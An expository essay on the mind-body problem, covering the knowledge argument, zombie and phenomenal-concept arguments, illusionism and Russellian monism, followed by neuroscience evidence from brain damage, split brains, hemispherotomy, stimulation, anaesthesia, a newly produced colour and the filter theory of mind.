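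Jackson eventually rejected his own argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he reasons that Mary's new knowledge has purely physical causes, since he thinks non-physical minds do not act on brains. He also holds that an opinion should not go beyond what the best theory of its causes requires. So Mary should not conclude that she has learned something non-physical.

Jackson also tries to explain why Mary seems to learn something new when she first sees red. He argues that seeing red is an unusually quick way of getting complicated information about what is going on inside us and how it relates to other things. We usually have to gather information from many places to find out that a drug slows a disease, but we can see at a glance that an object is round. Because the information we get from seeing red comes so easily, he argues, we mistake it for information about a simple inner quality.

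Jackson's reason for changing his mind depends on causal closure, and the case for that is good. His explanation of the mistake is weaker, because someone who found the original argument convincing will ask why getting information quickly should feel like anything.

### Kripke on heat and pain

Saul Kripke pointed out that an identity such as "heat is the motion of molecules" could not have been false if both names always refer to the same thing, because that thing could not have existed without itself. Yet it seems that heat could have turned out to be something else.

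Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, explains this impression by separating heat from the sensation of heat. Something other than moving molecules could have given some creatures the sensation we get from a fire. When we seem to imagine heat without moving molecules, we are really imagining such a case, in which the sensation occurs but its cause is not heat.

It also seems that C-fibres could fire without any pain. The same explanation fails here, because anything that feels like pain is pain, and C-fibre firing that nobody feels as pain is firing without pain. So if C-fibres could have fired without being felt as pain, the firing and the pain are not the same thing.

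Kripke illustrates the contrast between heat and pain by imagining God creating the world. To make heat, God need only make molecules move, though making them *feel* hot also requires creatures with sensations. After making C-fibres fire, it seems God would still have to decide whether the creature feels pain, a tickle or nothing. But if the firing were the pain, God would have nothing left to decide.

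Functionalism faces the same objection. Levine describes an example from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined the whole population of China organised so that its members' interactions played the causal role of pain. It seems possible that this nation would not be in pain, in which case playing that role is not the same as being in pain.

Kripke admitted that he had not excluded every reply, and Levine himself thought that a materialist could simply deny the impression that the neurons could fire without the pain. The philosopher Christopher Hill has tried to explain why we would have this impression even if it were wrong. Picturing neurons and imagining a feeling use different mental capacities, so a person can do one without the other even if the neurons' firing is the feeling. Chalmers objects that a psychologist could explain any impression of possibility in this way, including the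 correct impression that there could be red squares. Hill's explanation therefore does not show that the impression about pain is mistaken, but it does show that we would probably have it either way, which makes the impression weaker evidence.

### Zombies

A zombie, in this debate, is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a conscious person that has no experience. It walks, talks and complains of toothache, but there is nothing it is like to be it. Chalmers gives the argument in roughly this form:

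1. A world with all the physical facts of our world but no experience is conceivable.
2. If such a world is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

"Conceivable" means that careful reflection reveals no contradiction in the idea. "Possible" means that it could have been true, even if the laws of nature had to be different. Chalmers thinks zombies probably could not exist in our world, because its laws tie experience to brains. But physicalism claims that the physical facts guarantee experience whatever the laws are. If a zombie world is possible, even under different laws, physicalism is false.

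Some physicalists deny that zombies are conceivable. Someone who has never seen Euclid's proof may think they can conceive of a largest prime number, but the idea contains a hidden contradiction. Perhaps a zombie is like this, and better neuroscience or clearer thinking will show why. Chalmers replies that new discoveries will add only more facts about arrangement and change, and he cannot see how these could ever contradict the absence of experience. Functionalists disagree, because they think a full account of what the brain does is already an account of experience.

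Jackson had avoided this argument in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* because it rests on an intuition that people sincerely dispute. He cited the philosopher Robert Kirk, who published a paper about zombies in 1974 and had come to doubt the intuition by 1979.

The more common reply from physicalists is that zombies may be conceivable but still impossible, because experience is in fact a physical process. Similarly, it is conceivable that water is not H₂O, since nobody could have ruled this out without chemistry, but if Kripke is right, it is not possible.

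Chalmers argues that the example of water supports him. When people conceive that water is not H₂O, they have in mind a world whose lakes contain some other clear liquid, often called XYZ. That world is possible, and their only mistake is to call its liquid "water". So what people conceive is still possible, although they may describe it wrongly.

He then considers two ways we could have misdescribed the zombie world. We could be wrong that its people lack consciousness, but then they would have experiences, and we were conceiving of a world with none. Or we could be wrong that their world is physically the same as ours. It would have to match ours on every measurement physicists could make but differ in the inner nature of its matter, and that difference would have to account for the lack of experience. Russellian monists believe this, so Chalmers concludes that either materialism is false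 or Russellian monism is true.

A physicalist can still say that the link between conceivability and possibility holds for water but not for experience. Chalmers finds this arbitrary, but his principle that whatever is conceivable is possible also supports a mirror-image argument against him. It seems conceivable that physicalism is true and the physical facts guarantee experience. By his principle, there is then a possible world in which they do. In the standard logic of possibility, a guarantee of this kind holds in every possible world if it holds in one, so zombies are impossible. Chalmers therefore has to say that zombies really are conceivable and physicalism only seems to be. Physicalists say the reverse, and it is hard to see how anyone could decide between them without already having a view about consciousness.

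### Concepts of experience

Many physicalists now grant both that zombies are conceivable and that Mary lacked something. Papineau says she lacked a phenomenal concept, which is a concept people use to think about an experience as they have it, as when someone tastes coffee and thinks "this taste". Physicalists disagree about how such concepts work. Some compare them to the concept of a plant that a walker can recognise on sight but cannot name or describe.

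On every version of this proposal, phenomenal concepts are so isolated from physical concepts that reasoning cannot connect them, even when both refer to the same brain state. According to *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, however much physical information people have, they can therefore always think that it might all be true while *this* feeling was absent. If so, physicalists should expect the gap, and it is no evidence that experience is non-physical.

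Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, attacks every version of this strategy with a single argument, known as his master argument. He asks whether we can conceive of a creature that is physically just like us but lacks C, the feature of our concepts that is supposed to explain the gap.

- If we can, then C has an explanatory gap of its own, and the physicalist has explained one mystery with another.
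- If we cannot, then zombies have C. But zombies do not know what we know about experience, since they have none, so C cannot explain why we are in the situation we are in.

Physicalists would most naturally accept that zombies have C. A zombie Mary would leave her room, see a tomato and say that she had never known red was like this. She would also find a gap between her physics and whatever she was now thinking about. So C explains why a creature would believe in a gap, and the physicalist may say that this is all that needs explaining. Chalmers thinks there is more to explain, because we learn something about experience and a zombie does not. In *Leaving the Dream Behind*, Murillo-Lara (2023) objects that Chalmers gives the wrong reason why zombies cannot be in our situation.

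The master argument shows that phenomenal concepts will not explain experience to someone who thinks it is non-physical. But the phenomenal concept strategy was meant to show only that physicalism is consistent with the explanatory gap. The argument seems to refute this weaker claim only if one assumes that zombies would lack something real.

### Illusionism

Illusionists do not try to explain phenomenal consciousness as people usually conceive of it, because they think it does not exist. Daniel Dennett, whose work inspired much of this view, treated people's reports about their experience as the data to explain. Keith Frankish, who gave illusionism its name, accepts that people see, hurt and think, but denies that these states have the indescribable inner qualities that introspection seems to find in them. In *Delusions of consciousness*, Susan Blackmore (2016) describes his aim as replacing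 the hard problem with the "illusion problem" of why phenomenal consciousness seems to exist and why the illusion is so powerful.

The obvious objection is that an illusion is itself an experience. If it seems to me that I am in pain, then something feels like pain, and that feeling is what needed explaining. In most illusions, things differ from how they seem, but Kripke argued that there is no such difference with pain.

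Frankish answers that an illusion need not contain the thing it is an illusion of. In an exchange published as *Phenomenal Consciousness*, he discusses a static picture of a spiral that seems to move. Nothing spirals on the page or in the viewer's head, but the brain represents movement. He thinks inner qualities likewise exist only in the sense that ghosts do, as things people's minds represent.

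So the dispute is about what "seems" means. For an illusionist, it seems to a person that they are in pain when their brain represents them as being in a certain state and this affects what they believe, say and do. Chalmers points out that "represent" can mean being in a brain state with these effects, or having an experience *as if* something were so. If the illusionist means the first, their explanation still leaves out the feeling, and if they mean the second, it already assumes the feeling.

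The spiral is also a less helpful example than it appears, because we can check with a ruler that nothing on the page moves but have no independent check on whether pains have an inner quality. Frankish concedes in *Not Disillusioned* (2016) that we have a strong intuition that they do. He thinks that while neuroscience is at such an early stage, the rational policy is to distrust that intuition and see how far the illusionist research programme gets. That seems a reasonable research policy, but it is not yet a reason to believe that the intuition is false.

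### Dualist laws and the inner nature of matter

People who find the arguments against physicalism convincing still have to explain how experience fits into nature. Chalmers proposes adding it to the list of basic things, as Maxwell and others did with charge and electromagnetic forces in the nineteenth century, when mechanical processes could not explain electrical and magnetic phenomena. He would also add basic laws specifying which physical processes come with which experiences. These laws would not change the laws of physics.

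This is a form of property dualism, and it usually leads to the epiphenomenalism that the argument from physics made hard to accept. It also makes the accuracy of our reports about our experiences a matter of luck. If the laws linking brains to experience are independent of everything else, they could have given a person who screams and says "that hurts" a pleasant warm feeling. Chalmers admits that the match between what people say and what they feel is an odd coincidence for a basic law to produce.

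Russellian monism avoids the coincidence by making experience part of the inner nature of matter. In the panpsychist version, that nature consists of simple experiences. In another version, basic matter has "protophenomenal" properties, which can together make up experiences but are not experiences themselves. A Russellian monist can then say that Mary did not know everything about matter, since her lessons covered only what matter does.

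The serious difficulty is the combination problem. Laying bricks is enough to make a wall, but it is much less clear how the tiny experiences of billions of particles could add up to one person's view of a room. William James illustrated the problem in 1890 by pointing out that if twelve men each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence, nobody thinks the whole sentence. Chalmers calls this easily the most serious problem for the view and says we have no real understanding of how experiences combine.

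Some Russellian monists attach experience to large-scale brain states rather than to particles. But if the particles already account for everything the brain does, the large-scale experience has no effects, and the view faces the same problem as epiphenomenalism.

*David Chalmers, The Character of Consciousness*, a review of a later book by Chalmers, raises another problem. Suppose that the inner nature of matter guarantees a certain experience. If a person could not work out this connection by reasoning alone, they could conceive of the matter without the experience even though the matter could not exist without it, which contradicts the zombie argument. If they could work it out, a person in pain should be able to choose between hypotheses about the inner nature of the matter in their own brain by thinking about the pain, which would be surprising.

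### Why experiments do not settle it

Most of these positions make the same predictions about the brain:

| Position | Do the known laws of physics fix what neurons do? | What would an exact physical copy of a person, made in our world, experience? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theory and functionalism | Yes | The same as the person, because the physical facts guarantee it |
| Illusionism | Yes | Nothing with inner qualities, like the person, but it would report the same |
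| Property dualism without interaction | Yes | The same, because of a law of nature |
| Russellian monism and panpsychism | Yes | The same, if its matter has the same inner nature |
| Interactionist dualism | No, or not completely | Probably the same, if minds arise from brains by law |

Anaesthetics should remove experience on all of these views, and a stimulating electrode should change it. Only interactionism predicts that some neurons behave in a way that known physics does not account for. (Idealists, who think that the physical world depends on mind, usually expect the ordinary laws of physics to hold too.)

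Chalmers describes a version of interactionism that might one day be testable. In the textbook version of quantum theory, a particle can be in a combination of several states until a measurement leaves it in just one. Physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement. If conscious observation does, consciousness has a physical effect. Theories that differ on when the change to one state happens predict slightly different results, though in 2003 the differences were far too small to measure. Even if experiments confirmed the idea, a mind that did not change the usual quantum probabilities would still have trouble influencing what a person does.

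Experiments will not show whether Mary learns a new fact, either. Knut Nordby, a Norwegian scientist, was a rough counterpart to her: he studied the physiology of colour vision, but his own retinas had no cones, the cells that colour vision needs. If surgeons could give someone like him working cones, he would surely say that he had found out what red was like. Lewis would have expected him to say so, and so would Jackson, both before and after he changed his mind, so the answer would not settle the question.

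Zombies are even further beyond the reach of experiment, because a zombie would by definition produce the same brain scans and give the same answers as a conscious person. The dispute is about whether the idea of a zombie contains a hidden contradiction and, if it doesn't, whether that shows zombies are possible. Experiments can show only what happens under the actual laws of nature, and nearly everyone in the debate agrees that zombies do not exist under those laws.

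Neuroscience may be more useful for deciding whether to trust introspection. Researchers could find the mechanisms that lead people to judge that their experiences have a quality no physical description captures. If those mechanisms would produce the judgement whether or not it was true, an outside observer would have no reason to believe it. Chalmers accepts this but holds that each person has better evidence in their own experience. An illusionist will answer that the same mechanisms produce people's confidence in that evidence.

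The form of the laws linking brains to experience might also provide a hint. Chalmers suggests that if the simplest laws involve microscopic properties, this would favour Russellian monism, and if they involve larger-scale features of the brain, this would favour some kind of dualism. But a functionalist would also expect larger-scale features, so that result would not count against physicalism.

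## What happens to experience when the brain is changed

Experiments can show how closely a person's experience follows the state of their brain, though not whether zombies are possible. Wine alters mood, and a blow to the head can knock someone out. Researchers can now often say which small change in the brain will alter which part of an experience.

### Losing colour, motion and sight

A stroke on the underside of the back of the brain can destroy colour vision. People with this condition, cerebral achromatopsia, describe seeing the world in shades of grey, though the cones in their eyes still work. If the damage is only on the right side, the left half of a lawn may look grey while the right half still looks green. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a painter, Jonathan I., who lost his colour vision after a car accident and found that he could no longer imagine colours or dream in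 them. Other patients can still imagine colours, so seeing and imagining them probably depend on partly different tissue.

In 1983 Josef Zihl and colleagues described a woman, L.M., who had lost the ability to see movement after damage to both sides of her visual cortex. She could still recognise objects and colours, and could follow movement by touch and hearing. But tea coming out of a pot looked frozen to her, so she could not tell when to stop pouring, and a car that had seemed far away was suddenly close.

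L.M. lost the ability to see motion but kept colour vision, whereas people with achromatopsia can lose colour vision and still see motion. Together, these cases show that brain damage does not merely weaken vision in general, since then the more fragile ability would always go first. Cases as clear as L.M.'s are extremely rare, because strokes seldom damage only one such area.

Damage to the primary visual cortex causes blindness in the matching part of the visual field. In the early 1970s surgeons removed part of this region from a patient known as D.B., who then reported seeing nothing to the left of where he was looking. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues showed him things there and asked him to guess where or what they were. He pointed to spots of light fairly accurately, told an X from an O far more often than chance, and was surprised to hear how well he had done. Weiskrantz called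 this blindsight. Another patient, T.N., lost the primary visual cortex on both sides to two strokes. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues persuaded him to walk down a corridor without his cane, and he avoided obstacles they had put there without knowing it. He could probably do this because some signals from the eye bypass the primary visual cortex.

Sceptics such as the philosopher Ian Phillips think that people with blindsight do see something, but very faintly. Someone who sees a dim smudge may deny seeing anything and still do well when they must choose between two answers, and some patients do report a vague feeling that something happened. In 1997 Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested this explanation on a patient called G.Y. He was more sensitive when choosing between two alternatives than when answering yes or no, and a reluctance to say "yes" could not fully explain the difference.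 Both sides accept that the injury removed most visual experience from one part of the visual field, but they disagree about whether any remains.

### Cutting the connection between the hemispheres

The corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres, joins the two hemispheres of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. Each hemisphere receives input mainly from the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left one can produce speech. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes what can happen when an experimenter shows such a patient the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says they saw "dog" but draws a fire with their left hand, and patients never report seeing a hot dog.

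Roger Sperry, who pioneered this research, concluded that these patients have two separate streams of experience. But outside the laboratory, they mostly behave and feel like one person. *Hemispheric disparity theory*, a 2026 paper, presents the puzzle as three statements that cannot all be true: each person has one mind that comes from one integrated brain, the surgery produces two separate conscious experiences, and the patients' experience is largely unified.

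A patient's hand sometimes reaches for clothes that the patient does not want to wear. According to *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, patients regard the hand as an annoying limb and do not report a second personality. But these reports usually come from the left hemisphere, which might not have access to a second personality if there were one.

In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reopened the question of whether split-brain surgery divides consciousness. They tested two patients who could report, in words or with either hand, whether and where something had appeared anywhere in view, but who could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto concluded that the surgery divides perception but leaves one conscious subject. Critics replied that one hemisphere may pick up hints from the other, for example by watching what a hand does, and that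 each has some control over both arms. Researchers have studied only a small group of these patients closely, and *Split-Brain*, a 2020 review, points out that their operations differed. Surgeons cut every nerve bundle joining the hemispheres in some patients and only the corpus callosum in others.

Bekir and colleagues compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery with a man, B.T., who had kept about one centimetre of his at the back. The patients did tasks that one hemisphere could do alone and tasks that needed both, such as naming an object held in the left hand. The back of the corpus callosum mainly connects visual areas, so the researchers expected B.T. to combine only visual information across the hemispheres. He also combined touch and language, as if he had never had the operation, while the other three showed the usual failures. B.T. is only one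 case, and his brain had much longer to reorganise, since he was tested about six or seven years after surgery and the others after six to 34 months.

Brain scans also suggest that a few remaining fibres can be enough to keep activity in the two hemispheres linked. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025) reports that patients with some fibres left kept widespread links of this kind. A complete cut removes most of them, though according to an abstract from a Cognitive Neuroscience Society meeting, activity in some areas for touch and movement still appears to be coordinated.

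Researchers have not settled whether a fully split brain has one subject of experience or two, and the question may not have a sharp answer. Physicalists can accept that possibility without much difficulty, since the connections between two hemispheres come in degrees, but it is harder to accept for anyone who agrees with Descartes that a mind cannot have parts.

### A hemisphere on its own

Surgeons who treat severe epilepsy in children sometimes disconnect an entire hemisphere from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. After this operation, called hemispherotomy, the child can still talk and think with the other hemisphere. The isolated one receives no signals from the senses, except sometimes smell, and cannot move any part of the body, so nobody can ask it whether it experiences anything. If it does, it would be what researchers call an "island of awareness".

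Early brain scans gave conflicting hints about whether a surgically isolated hemisphere is conscious. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, found that the isolated hemisphere in two children most resembled the brains of patients in a minimally conscious state. A later study of more patients found that the isolated hemisphere still had the usual networks, including one that is active when people daydream. But these networks can also persist in coma and under anaesthesia, so their presence doesn't establish that the hemisphere is conscious.

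Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, made EEG recordings of ten awake children before surgery and between seven months and three years afterwards. Seven had lost the connections of a whole hemisphere and three those of a large part of one. The power of the EEG at frequency f follows roughly

P(f) = c × f^k,

where c is a constant and k is negative, because slow waves are stronger than fast ones. The more negative k is, the more the slow waves dominate, as they do in deep sleep and under most anaesthetics. After surgery, k was lower on the isolated side in all ten children. In nine of them it lay outside the range of 44 healthy children who were awake, and the average was close to that of deep sleep. The connected side looked awake.

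Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated hemisphere is probably absent or reduced. They are right to be cautious, because slow waves don't rule out experience. People report some kind of experience in about 30% of awakenings from the deepest non-REM sleep, and children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have strong slow waves while awake and conscious.

The isolated hemisphere has lost input from the brainstem and thalamus as well as from the other hemisphere. Losing the brainstem and thalamus input seems to matter more, since the connected hemisphere stayed awake without input from the isolated one. Split-brain patients provide some support for this. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* reports that slow waves cross between their hemispheres less often, but that cutting the corpus callosum in adulthood does not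 allow one hemisphere to sleep while the other is awake. Presumably both still receive the same arousing signals.

### Stimulating the brain

In 1968 Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin placed electrodes on the visual cortex of a blind woman. When they passed a current through one, she saw a small spot of light, called a phosphene, and its position in her visual field depended on which electrode they used.

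People with severe epilepsy sometimes have electrodes in their brains for days so that doctors can find where their seizures begin. Fox, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, collected what 67 such patients reported when a neurologist stimulated 1,537 sites. About 37% of the sites produced a noticeable effect, and the rate depended heavily on the network:

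| Network | Mainly involved in | Sites stimulated | Sites with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somatomotor | Touch and movement | 291 | 55% |
| Visual | Sight | 182 | 52% |
| Salience | Noticing what matters | 210 | 50% |
| Dorsal attention | Directing attention | 71 | 39% |
| Frontoparietal | Planning and control | 169 | 32% |
| Limbic | Emotion and memory | 195 | 24% |
| Default | Daydreaming and thinking about oneself | 419 | 21% |

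In the visual network, 87% of the effects were visual, such as a blue and silver star or small flickers of colour. The networks lower in the table produced fewer but more varied effects, including emotions and memories. Suggestion explains little of this, because patients reported an effect only 11 of the 116 times the neurologist pretended to stimulate.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the silent sites contribute nothing to experience. Fox and colleagues think that the current may fade quickly in regions with many long-distance connections. Neurons there also tend to respond to complicated combinations of things, so activating half a million of them at once may not add up to any particular experience. (Stimulating the cortex also rarely causes pain, which matters to a dispute between theories that a later section covers.)

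A 45-year-old man had two electrodes on his right fusiform gyrus, a strip on the underside of the brain, over tissue that responded almost twice as strongly to faces as to other things. When the neurologist stimulated this tissue while the man looked at someone in the room, he said, "You just turned into somebody else. Your face metamorphosed." He described drooping, distorted features but said everything else looked the same. He reported such changes during real stimulation (seven trials) but not during sham stimulation (four trials) or stimulation of nearby sites (three trials). When he looked at a television and the words on a balloon, they changed only slightly.

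That experiment involved only one person, but other studies have found similar effects. In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, a larger study, doctors stimulated 52 sites in the fusiform area. Patients reported distorted faces only when the current was real rather than sham, and only at some of the 24 face-selective sites. *Electrical stimulation of the left and right human fusiform gyrus* (2014) found that only stimulation on the right changed how faces looked. Stimulating such sites on the left caused phosphenes and other visual effects, which nobody would have predicted from recordings alone.

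A stronger test is whether stimulation can make a person see a face where there is none. In one patient, Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) stimulated sites that responded most strongly to faces, and he saw faces on the objects in front of him. When they stimulated sites that responded most strongly to colour, he saw rainbows. The face area therefore has a causal role in seeing faces. But it may not be enough by itself to produce the experience, because the current also affects connected areas.

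### How anaesthetics work, and how to oppose them

Most general anaesthetics strengthen a brake that the brain already has. Neurons release a chemical called GABA, which opens channels in the next cell. Chloride ions, which are negatively charged, flow in and keep the cell's voltage away from its firing threshold. Propofol and gases such as isoflurane attach to these channels, called GABA-A receptors, and hold them open for longer. Ketamine mainly blocks NMDA receptors, through which neurons excite each other, and people who wake from it often describe vivid dreams. (Some researchers think that anaesthetics also act on tiny tubes inside neurons, an idea that belongs to the later discussion of the brain's material.)

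These drugs disturb communication within the cortex and between the cortex and the thalamus. *The Consciousness of Pain* summarises evidence that their effects below the cortex lower arousal, while their effects in the cortex impair the contents of experience. In *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex*, Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues (2020) recorded from 845 neurons in two macaques that were awake, asleep, or anaesthetised with isoflurane or propofol. In the cortical areas they studied, only the deep layers fired less under anaesthesia. Neurons in the central lateral thalamus, which receives arousing signals from the brainstem, also fired more slowly, and activity in different layers of the cortex became less synchronised. Natural sleep had similar effects.

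The researchers then kept the monkeys under stable anaesthesia for at least two hours and, without stopping the drug, passed a current through the thalamus. At some sites the monkeys opened their eyes, blinked, reached out and pulled away when someone pinched a toe. Across 261 periods of stimulation, arousal rose when the current was on and fell afterwards. The effect was strongest near the centre of the central lateral thalamus, and only stimulation at 50 pulses per second worked reliably. Even at that frequency, it clearly roused the monkeys in only 55 of 226 cases, mostly because many electrodes were in the wrong place. Successful stimulation also partly restored the waking pattern in the cortex.

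This is strong evidence that a small region can control arousal, but monkeys cannot say whether they experienced anything. *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness* describes a similar experiment in which researchers also used sounds to look for signs of awareness. *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* (2026) points out that the researchers did not run the sound test at the control site, where stimulation had no effect on the monkeys' behaviour.

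Thalamic stimulation can also reduce consciousness, as Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues discuss in *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness* (2022). *Thalamus and consciousness*, a 2025 review, reports that stimulating the central lateral thalamus at certain frequencies caused spells resembling absence seizures in one awake primate. In an absence seizure, a person briefly stares and stops responding.

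Patients under anaesthesia can be conscious without moving, because anaesthetists often give a second drug that paralyses the muscles. In 2017 Robert Sanders and colleagues used a tight cuff to keep this drug out of one forearm in 260 patients, and asked them to squeeze a hand soon after a tube had been put into their windpipe. Twelve did. Few such patients remember anything afterwards, so asking people when they wake up underestimates how often anaesthesia fails to remove experience.

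### Stopping the brain's electrical activity

Surgeons who repair the aorta sometimes have to stop the patient's circulation. To protect the brain, they first cool the body, often to about 18 °C. At around that temperature the EEG goes flat, and it can stay flat for half an hour or more before they restore blood flow and warm the patient. Some patients suffer strokes or problems with thinking, but most wake up as recognisably the same people, with their old memories.

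The usual explanation is that long-term memories depend on lasting changes in the connections between neurons, which survive when the neurons stop firing. A flat EEG does not prove that every neuron is silent, but continuous electrical activity across the brain clearly isn't needed to preserve a memory. A dualist might reply that the memories were in the mind all along, but it is then hard to explain why the patient Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of events after surgeons removed parts of his inner temporal lobes in 1953.

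### The body's contribution

A complete injury to the spinal cord in the neck stops nearly all feeling and voluntary movement below the injury, yet the person remains fully conscious. Signals through the spinal cord supply much of what people feel, but consciousness does not depend on them.

Spinal injuries may also affect the strength of emotions. In 1966 George Hohmann, who was himself paralysed, published interviews with 25 men with spinal injuries. Many reported less intense fear and anger than before their injuries, especially those injured high in the spine, and one described "a mental kind of anger". This fits William James's theory that an emotion is largely the feeling of changes in the body. But the men were relying on memory for the comparison, and later studies, including one by Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues in 1988, found that people with such injuries still have intense emotions.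 The injuries also leave many of the body's signals intact. The vagus nerve connects the heart and gut to the brain without passing through the spinal cord, hormones reach the brain through the blood, and the face can still move and feel.

Signals from the face may have a small influence of their own. In *Smiling muscle stimulation alters neural processing during emotional face comparison*, Baker, Lisi and colleagues (2026) describe their earlier finding that electrically stimulating the muscles used for smiling makes people more likely to see other faces as happy.

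### Predicting a new colour

In most of these cases, researchers changed the brain and then asked what had happened. Vision scientists can sometimes work in the other direction, because they know a lot about the first stage of colour vision. People normally have three types of cone cell, L, M and S, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. If L, M and S stand for how active each type is, the hue and saturation of a colour depend on proportions such as

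m = M / (L + M + S).

Any light that excites M cones also excites L or S cones, because their sensitivity ranges overlap. So no ordinary light can bring m close to 1.

Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, bypassed this limit by aiming light at individual cells. In each of five people, they identified the type of 1,000 to 2,000 cones in a small patch of the retina. They filmed the patch in infrared to follow the eye's small movements and fired 100,000 tiny laser pulses per second at chosen cones. When they aimed only at M cones, people saw a square, almost twice as wide as the full moon, in a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen before. Fong and colleagues called this colour "olo".

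The five people made 222 colour matches. Even the purest blue-green laser light was less saturated than olo, so people had to add white to olo before the two matched. They rated olo's saturation 4 out of 4, against an average of 2.9 for the purest ordinary lights of a similar hue. When the researchers deliberately made the pulses land two cones away from their targets, the new colour disappeared and people saw the laser's usual colour. The results suggest that even when the pulses were aimed at their targets, only about a third of the light that cones absorbed went into the intended cells, so nobody has yet seen what pure M activity looks like.

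The vision scientist John Barbur has objected that olo is a more saturated green rather than a new colour. That depends on what counts as new, but either way, Fong and colleagues predicted from the properties of cones roughly where olo should lie among the other colours, and people's judgements put it there.

The people in the experiment were a little like Jackson's Fred, who sees a colour that others do not. This supports one part of Jackson's story, because no one would have learned what olo looks like from the measurements that predicted its position.

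### A proposed test with ultrasound

Most direct experiments on the human brain involve people who already need surgery, and electrodes can be placed only where doctors have a medical reason to examine. Transcranial focused ultrasound may remove this restriction. A device outside the head sends sound waves through the skull so that they meet at one point, where the pressure can alter the activity of neurons. It can reach deep structures with a resolution of millimetres, whereas magnetic stimulation from outside the head mainly affects the surface of the brain.

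In *The Tantalizing Possibility Of Locating Consciousness In The Brain* (August 2026), the MIT scientist Daniel Freeman says he would like to test his suspicion that experience arises in old brain structures such as the upper brainstem and hypothalamus, while the cortex does most of its computing unconsciously and supplies them with results. He notes that stimulating deep structures can cause intense feelings, while stimulating much of the prefrontal cortex often has little effect. He also cites experiments, beginning in the 1920s, in which cats without a cortex could still do a surprising amount.

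Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. Fox and colleagues have other explanations for the quiet regions, and nobody knows whether the cats experienced anything. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *New tool could tell us how consciousness works* describes the "roadmap" that Freeman and his co-authors published for studying the question with ultrasound in healthy people. Their first experiments will target the visual cortex and areas of the frontal cortex. In Nautilus' *The search for where consciousness lives in the brain*, Freeman says that showing that neurons responded is different from showing that "a person saw light".

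This would improve on studies that only record activity, but people can sometimes hear the pulses, so researchers need a convincing sham version. Stimulating a deep structure also changes activity in the cortex, as it did in Redinbaugh's monkeys, so a feeling that followed could depend on either. To tell which, researchers would need to stimulate one while recording from the other, and preferably suppress each in turn. Bownds (2026), in *Transcranial focused ultrasound for identifying the neural substrate of conscious perception*, calls the proposal a "pie in the sky advertisement" for a tool that still faces regulatory hurdles.

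### How much the dependence proves

The evidence shows that experience depends very closely on the brain. Damage can remove colour from half of a person's view, and aiming light at the right cones can make a colour more saturated than any natural one. This is hard to explain if a separate mind does the seeing and uses the brain only as an instrument. Someone whose glasses break notices that they can no longer see well, but some people blinded by damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see, and describe things that are not there. The damage seems to affect their judgement as well as the information that reaches them. A defender of the separate mind can answer that the brain filters or limits what the mind is aware of, and the next section examines this reply.

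Property dualists don't face this difficulty, because they expect the same results from these experiments as physicalists. Levine's explanatory gap also remains, because a formula that correctly places olo among the other colours doesn't explain why activity in M cones should look like anything.

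## Whether the brain produces experience or filters it

Someone who believes the mind is separate from the brain can argue that injuries and electrodes alter experience because they alter what it passes through. In the same way, breaking a pane in a stained-glass window changes the colours on a church floor, even though the window does not produce the light.

James gave this reply its best-known form in *Human Immortality*, a lecture from the 1890s. He accepted that thought is a function of the brain but pointed out that there are different kinds of function. A kettle produces steam, but a prism only transmits light that comes from somewhere else, and the keys of an organ let air out through one pipe or another without making the air. If the brain is like the prism or the organ, damage to it would change or block a person's stream of experience, as doctors observe. Death would end that stream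 in this world but leave its source intact.

James stressed that laboratory evidence shows only that consciousness and brain activity vary together. The theories that the brain produces consciousness and that it transmits consciousness both go beyond this evidence. He thought nobody could describe how either process works, so for the purposes of debate the theories were "exactly on a par". He also saw an advantage in the transmission theory, because consciousness would not have to start from nothing in every new brain.

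The filter theory compares the brain to a prism. Anyone can remove a prism and see the white light, but nobody has found a way to observe consciousness without a brain. James thought that reports of apparitions and of mediums who knew strangers' secrets might supply the missing evidence, and he believed some of them. Parapsychologists have not since found an effect that other laboratories can reliably repeat.

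He also left open whether the consciousness that survived would still be a particular person. Brain damage can change a person's memory and character. If the filter supplies memory and character, what remains without it may have little in common with the person who died.

### Analytic idealism

If James's source influences what neurons do, it conflicts with the evidence for causal closure. The philosopher and computer scientist Bernardo Kastrup avoids this conflict by denying that the brain is a separate thing for a mind to act on. On his view, analytic idealism, a single consciousness makes up all of reality. Each person is a part of it that has lost touch with the rest, and a brain is what such a part looks like from outside. Pain and the firing of neurons are then a single process, as identity theorists say, but the process is fundamentally mental.

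In *Christof Koch* (2026), an interview in Beshara Magazine, Koch explains this by comparing a person to a whirlpool in the ocean, which keeps its shape for some decades and then dissolves, while the water remains. He traces the image to Schopenhauer. By this comparison, "filter" is a loose word for the brain, since a whirlpool doesn't filter anything.

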